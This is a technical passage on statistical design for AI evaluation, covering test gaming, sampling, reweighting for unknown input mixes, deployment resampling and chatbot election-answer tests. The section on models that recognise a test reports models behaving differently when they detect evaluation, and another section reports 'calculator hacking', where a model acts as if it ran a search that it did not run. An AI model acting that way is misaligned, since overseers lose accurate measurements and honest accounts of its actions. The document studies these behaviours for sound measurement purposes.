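Suppose an evaluator chooses an optimal subset of 100 items from a pool of 10,000 and publishes the list. The model fails 5% of the pool, or 500 items, including five in the subset. The developer finds and fixes those five failures without improving the model on anything else. The measured failure rate falls from 5% to 0, but the rate on the full pool falls only to 495/10,000, or 4.95%.

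| | Failures before | Failures after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published subset of 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Pool of 10,000 | 500 | 495 | 5% | 4.95% |

An evaluator who treated the subset as a random sample would calculate a 95% upper bound of about 3%, well below the true rate. Each repair lowers the measured rate by 1 percentage point but the pool's rate by only 0.01 points. If the estimate weights some items more heavily, the developer can repair the failed items with the most weight first.

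Keeping the list of selected items secret may not prevent gaming, because anyone with the pool, the features, the assumed noise variances and the algorithm can reproduce the optimal design or come close. Access to these inputs also lets outsiders check a design's efficiency. Gaming is easier when the design uses few items. An optimal design with ten features may need at most 55 distinct feature vectors, and if each vector belongs to only one item, a developer who knows the design has at most 55 items to work on.

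Drawing a new random sample of items after the developer has finalized the model removes this opportunity. Each item in the pool then has a 1% chance of selection, and the measured rate averages 4.95% after the five repairs. To lower that average to zero, the developer would have to fix all 500 failures, which would also lower the pool's rate to zero. Random designs also protect against errors in the assumed statistical model, but here the timing of the draw matters more, because a developer can target a random list published in advance as easily as an optimal one.

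Unequal selection probabilities keep the estimate unbiased but give the developer a way to reduce its precision. In the earlier pool of 1,000 items, the evaluator tested the 200 items that a surrogate had flagged with probability ½ and the others with probability ⅛, and 40 of the 60 failures were among the flagged items. If the developer fixes those 40, the true rate falls from 6% to 2%, and the weighted estimate remains unbiased. However, its standard error is now 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for an equal-probability sample of the same expected size, because the remaining failures are all among the unflagged items, which the evaluator tests less often.

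### What secrecy, rotation and random selection cost

Keeping test items secret prevents outsiders from finding badly written questions and errors in the answer key. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the tested model runs on the developer's own servers. Singh and colleagues note that providers that serve their models to Chatbot Arena from their own servers can collect every prompt sent to them. A secret list of items can therefore stop being secret after a single test, unless the developer agrees not to keep the prompts or the evaluator runs the model on separate servers.

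Rotation replaces the items after each round. A private pool of 10,000 items allows 100 rounds of 100 items without repeats, but new pools cost money to write and check. Rotation also makes it harder to compare models. Let each mark have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between two models' marks on the same item. The estimated difference between their failure rates has variance

2σ²(1 − r)/n

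if both models take the same n items, and 2σ²/n if each takes its own random sample from a large pool. With a correlation of 0.5, separate samples therefore need twice as many items. For 400 items and failure rates near 10%, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 percentage points with shared items and 2.1 with separate ones. Two versions of the same model may have a correlation of 0.9, in which case separate samples need ten times as many items.

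An evaluator can avoid most of this loss by collecting several fixed models, drawing one random list and running them all on it. Comparisons between rounds remain less precise unless the evaluator can rerun older models on the new list. Reusing some items in the next round also helps. If half the items are reused and r is 0.5, the standard error of a comparison across rounds falls from 2.1 points to 1.8. However, developers may already have seen the reused items, and any repairs they make to their models' failures on those items bias the comparison.

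Choosing different items for each model creates similar problems even without rotation. Ling and colleagues note that adaptive tests make results harder to compare directly and to reproduce, and they recommend recording the full sequence of items given to each model. They also recommend refreshing selected subsets that no longer cover the benchmark well or no longer separate new models.

For estimating a single failure rate, choosing items at random within groups of similar items reduces precision only slightly. The reduction is larger when random selection replaces a list optimised over detailed features, but developers can reproduce that list and target its items if the inputs used to create it are public.

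### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. They used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best.

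These scores depend on the transcripts as well as on the models' ability. In a separate analysis of six models, which model had produced the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in how test-like they appeared. Models can also recognize tests by their benchmark formatting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated a prompt's format from its context. With the two separated, the best open model scored only 0.62, and two models that had done better than chance on ordinary chat prompts fell to about 0.5. A model that reacts to formatting may therefore mistake some real requests for tests and miss tests that look like ordinary use.

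A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time when asked after the interaction, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. An evaluator who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming less common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise treats visible mentions as a lower bound on recognition.

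Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which stated awareness of being tested had little causal effect on open-weight reasoning models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In a third, fine-tuning models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer, without any mention of being tested. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences.

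A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time when it does not recognise a test and 5% when it does. If it recognises 12.5% of tests, the measured failure rate is

0.875 × 10% + 0.125 × 5% = 9.4%.

If it recognises 45.5%, the measured rate is 7.7%. The rate in real use could be 10% in both cases. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and a model's answer to a question asked after the interaction may not show what the model recognised at the time.

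Adding more items of the same kind or drawing them at random does not reduce this bias. Changing the number of items drawn at random from each group does not change it either, because each group keeps its target weight. A design that relies on a narrow set of items could make the bias larger or smaller, depending on how easily the model recognises them.

Models behave more safely when they mention a test, but this does not prove that recognising the test is the cause. Obviously harmful requests may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to refuse. Experiments that change a model's internal activations provide stronger evidence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which such changes altered how often models complied with harmful requests. The changes may also affect other behaviour, so an evaluator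 cannot use these results to correct a measured failure rate.

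## Evidence on failure rates when the inputs in real use are unknown

Every criterion for estimating an overall failure rate takes the target distribution as given. In c-optimality, the weights w(x) determine the vector c, and the equivalence theorem can be used to check whether a design is optimal for that c. If the weights are wrong, a design can satisfy the theorem's inequality at every item and still give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

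Changing each group's share of the test budget doesn't help when the inputs in real use are unknown. If group h has weight W_h and failure rate p_h, the usual estimate averages Σ W_h p_h over repeated draws whatever the shares are, and the shares affect only its variance.

A failure rate therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the model. Eshra and colleagues generated artificial prompts using a second language model's vocabulary, and found that the estimated probability of the same behaviour varied substantially depending on which second model they used.

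### The three-group example with different weights

In the earlier example, routine, difficult and adversarial prompts had weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, for an overall failure rate of 2.65%. Suppose the weights in real use are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. With the same failure rates of 0.5%, 5% and 30%, the true overall rate is

0.60 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.0605, or 6.05%.

Neyman allocation for the original weights has a standard error of 0.56 percentage points, so the gap of 3.4 points is about six standard errors. A typical 95% interval would run from 1.6% to 3.7%. Ten times the budget would narrow the interval, but it would still centre on 2.65%, and the gap would be 19 standard errors.

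### Publishing a rate for each group

If the evaluator publishes the three group rates and their standard errors, anyone with better weights can recalculate the overall rate. For new weights V_h and group standard errors s_h, the standard error of the new estimate is √(Σ V_h²s_h²). With 201 routine, 117 difficult and 82 adversarial items, the group standard errors are 0.5, 2.0 and 5.1 points, and the reweighted estimate has a standard error of 0.96 points. This is less precise than a design made for the new weights (0.83 points) but more precise than a simple random sample of 400 prompts from the new mix (1.19 points).

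The new weights have to come from somewhere. One option is to sort a random sample of m real conversations into the groups, which is often cheaper than marking the model's responses. Errors in the estimated weights then add a variance of about

(Σ V_hp_h² − P²)/m,

where P is the overall rate. With 1,000 conversations, this alone would give a standard error of 0.32 points, and the total rises only from 0.96 to 1.01. For this evaluator, learning the mix of prompts is a better use of effort than refining the allocation.

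### Protecting against every possible weighting

An evaluator who knows nothing about the weights could look for the design with the smallest worst-case variance. The variance of the estimated overall rate is (1/n) Σ W_h²σ_h²/ξ_h, where W_h is group h's weight, ξ_h is its share of the budget and σ_h² is the variance of its marks. This is convex in the weights, so it is largest when one group has all the weight, and the worst case is the largest value of σ_h²/(nξ_h).

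The average of σ_h²/ξ_h, weighted by the shares ξ_h, is Σ σ_h², so the largest ratio is at least Σ σ_h². The two are equal only if every group has the same ratio, which requires shares proportional to σ_h². In the example, this gives the G-optimal design from the earlier comparison, with shares of 2%, 18% and 80%, or 8 routine, 72 difficult and 320 adversarial items.

For the original weights, this protection raises the standard error from 0.56 to 2.04 percentage points (2.09 before rounding to whole items). A single failure among the eight routine items would add 10 points to the estimated overall rate. Under the new weights, the design's standard error is 1.67 points, which is also higher than the original design's. It protects against mixes that nobody expects, such as one in which every prompt is adversarial.

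### A narrower range of weights

A more useful design protects only against plausible weights. Because the variance is convex in the weights, the evaluator needs to check only the corners of the plausible set. If that set runs from the original mix to the new mix, the design made for the new mix has the smallest worst-case variance. It uses 102 routine, 132 difficult and 166 adversarial items.

A wider set might allow difficult prompts to make up 10% to 30% of use and adversarial prompts 2% to 20%, with routine prompts making up the rest. The worst mix is then 50% routine, 30% difficult and 20% adversarial, and the best design is Neyman allocation for that mix. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

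| What the design protects against | Items (routine, difficult, adversarial) | Original mix | New mix | Worst possible mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix only | 201, 117, 82 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 5.1 |
| Both mixes and those between | 102, 132, 166 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| The wider set | 73, 136, 191 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Every mix | 8, 72, 320 | 2.04 | 1.67 | 2.6 |
| Every mix and every failure rate | 134, 133, 133 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 4.0 |

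The last row is for an evaluator who knows neither the weights nor the failure rates. Each variance could then be as large as ¼, and an equal split has the best worst case. This is also the D-optimal design from the earlier comparison, and it does well here under both mixes.

None of these designs removes the uncertainty about the weights. Within the wider set, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 7.8%, even if the evaluator knew all three group rates exactly. An honest report would give that range, or a separate overall failure rate for each plausible mix.

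### What reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting assumes that each group's failure rate is the same in the pool as in real use. If the weights change from W_h to V_h and the failure rates from p_h to q_h, the overall rate changes by

Σ (V_h − W_h)p_h + Σ V_h(q_h − p_h).

Reweighting corrects the first sum but not the second. Suppose 80% of the adversarial items in the pool use old tricks, which succeed 20% of the time, and 20% use a new trick, which succeeds 70% of the time. The failure rate on the pool's adversarial items is 30%, as before. If the new trick makes up half of the adversarial prompts in real use, the failure rate on those prompts is 45% and the overall rate is 8.3%, but the reweighted estimate still centres on 6.05%.

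Splitting the adversarial group by type of trick would fix this error, but only if the evaluator knew that the distinction mattered. It would also leave fewer items in each group.

Inputs missing from the pool are a harder problem, because no weight can make up for an item that has no chance of selection. If a share u of real use has no counterpart in the pool and the model fails on the rest at rate P, its overall failure rate can be anywhere from (1 − u)P to (1 − u)P + u. With u = 5% and P = 6.05%, the range is 5.7% to 10.7%, and more tests from the same pool will not narrow it.

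### Operational testing

Software engineers have long drawn tests from an estimate of real use, called the operational profile. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure rate as the share of failures in a large set of inputs collected during the model's operation. It compares seven ways of sampling from such a set, using DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

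With 200 tests, simple random sampling was among the more accurate methods. On a set of 3,000 reviews, a stratified method found 79 failures, compared with 20 for simple random sampling, but it generally estimated accuracy less well, so finding failures and measuring their rate again required different samples. The reviews came from existing labelled datasets, so the experiment does not show how well past inputs represent future ones.

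### Resampling real conversations

OpenAI has tested that directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
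2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use an AI grader to count how often the responses fall into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour.
4. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The target distribution is therefore the recent traffic of an earlier model. The table compares three failure rates for GPT-5.4: the rate on difficult prompts selected because they had caused failures before, the rate predicted by resampling, and the rate observed after release.

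| Category | Difficult prompts | Predicted, per 100,000 responses | Observed, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |

On the difficult prompts, the failure rate for violence was about three times that for hate, but in real use hate failures were almost three times as common as violence failures. One category had no failures on the difficult prompts but produced 11 per 100,000 responses after release. The difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't predict failure rates in deployment or how the categories rank there.

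### How accurate the predictions were

When a category's observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, resampling predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two and still correlate well.

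A forecast that repeats the previous model's observed rate is a tougher comparison. Williams and colleagues had predicted that resampling would do better than this for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support the prediction. Resampling had the lower error in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where an evaluator most needs a forecast, resampling did better in eight. The researchers also improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes, so the predictions were not made entirely before release.

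The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also resampled GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because this keeps the user requests the same, any remaining difference from the observed rate must come from the test environment, such as tools that behave differently.

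The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' inputs was the smaller problem, but a factor of 2.5 is still slightly more than the ratio of 6.05% to 2.65% in the three-group example. The models were also successive versions in the same product, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are weak evidence about a model with new abilities or tools, which people might use in new ways.

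Resampled conversations also had the advantage of looking less like tests than conventional evaluations did. A separate detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for resampled conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The method needs far more than a few hundred tests. At the observed rate for harassment, 400 random conversations have a 78% chance of containing no failures. If they contain none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.75%, about 12 times the true rate. Resampling many more conversations is practical because an AI grader marks the responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes resampling as an addition to targeted evaluations and attempts to break the model, which are still needed for severe failures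 too rare to appear in the sample.

### Agents and their surroundings

Copying the environment is hardest for agents, whose actions change files, accounts and other systems. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release. It reports that 100 conversations take under ten minutes and that the simulation caught faulty tool calls. In the simulation, tools that could change a customer's account return invented responses, so it does not test for failures caused by the bank's own systems, by delays or by lasting changes to an account. Nubank therefore still bases release decisions on results with real customers.

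Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitator had no extra information, a second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Realistic transcripts don't prove that a failure rate is accurate, but the rates of misbehaviour were similar when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions.

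### What conversation logs leave out

Privacy rules limit which conversations researchers can study. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic through the developer interface and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. If people choose temporary chats for sensitive questions, the sample will contain too few of those questions. Researchers can't check this from the remaining conversations or from the agreement between predicted and observed rates, because both rates leave out the same users.

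Failures that the grader misses have a similar effect. If the grader detects only half of all failures both before and after release, the prediction will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the predicted one. Some kinds of deception are visible only in the model's written reasoning, so the grader could miss them both times if that reasoning doesn't state the intent to deceive. The grader also marks one response at a time, so it may miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. Experts could correct part of this error by grading a random sample of responses, but at failure rates of 10 or 50 per 100,000, a small sample would contain almost no failures.

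Outside evaluators usually have no access to private logs. Williams and colleagues instead resampled 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and in 64% of cases they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more. That is accurate enough to give a rough idea of which failures are common. WildChat consists of chats with older ChatGPT models, so it may work less well for other companies' products and is unlikely to represent agents.

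### The chatbot voting test

A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 took the opposite approach. It used current products, but its questions came word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. Gardner reports the results for seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

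The 13.9% figure averages products with very different rates. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four had an average rate of about 7%. In a hypothetical case where 60% of the voters who consult these products use ChatGPT, 2% Claude, 3% Copilot and 35% the others, the average rate would be about 10%. This calculation is possible only because Gardner published separate rates.

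The choice of questions also affects the measured error rate. Across all the test's questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The test covered close races for Congress and governor. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Reweighting the test's questions cannot show how well chatbots handle those requests. Autocomplete suggestions also reflect what people type into a search engine, which may be shorter and simpler than what they ask a chatbot.

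Other tests produced quite different figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. These results are compatible because an incomplete answer counts as a failure in one test but not necessarily in another, and a whole voter guide has more room for mistakes than a single answer.

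The tested system can also differ from the one voters use. If researchers send their questions through a developer interface but the public product adds its own safeguards or web search, they measure the error rate of a different system. They could reveal any difference by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both rates. Asking more questions through the developer interface alone would not reveal it.

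Use can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a sample from one week. On Election Day the share was more than 5%. If Claude gave wrong answers in a third of these conversations, they would add 0.17 percentage points to its overall failure rate in the earlier week and at least 1.7 points on Election Day, with no change in the model. The one-in-three rate covers only questions about how to vote, so the true effect was probably smaller.

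Companies also change their products during a test. CyberScoop reports that between two rounds of another study of election answers, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for election questions in private browsing mode and showed only links. The error rate measured for those summaries in the first round no longer applied to people searching in that mode.
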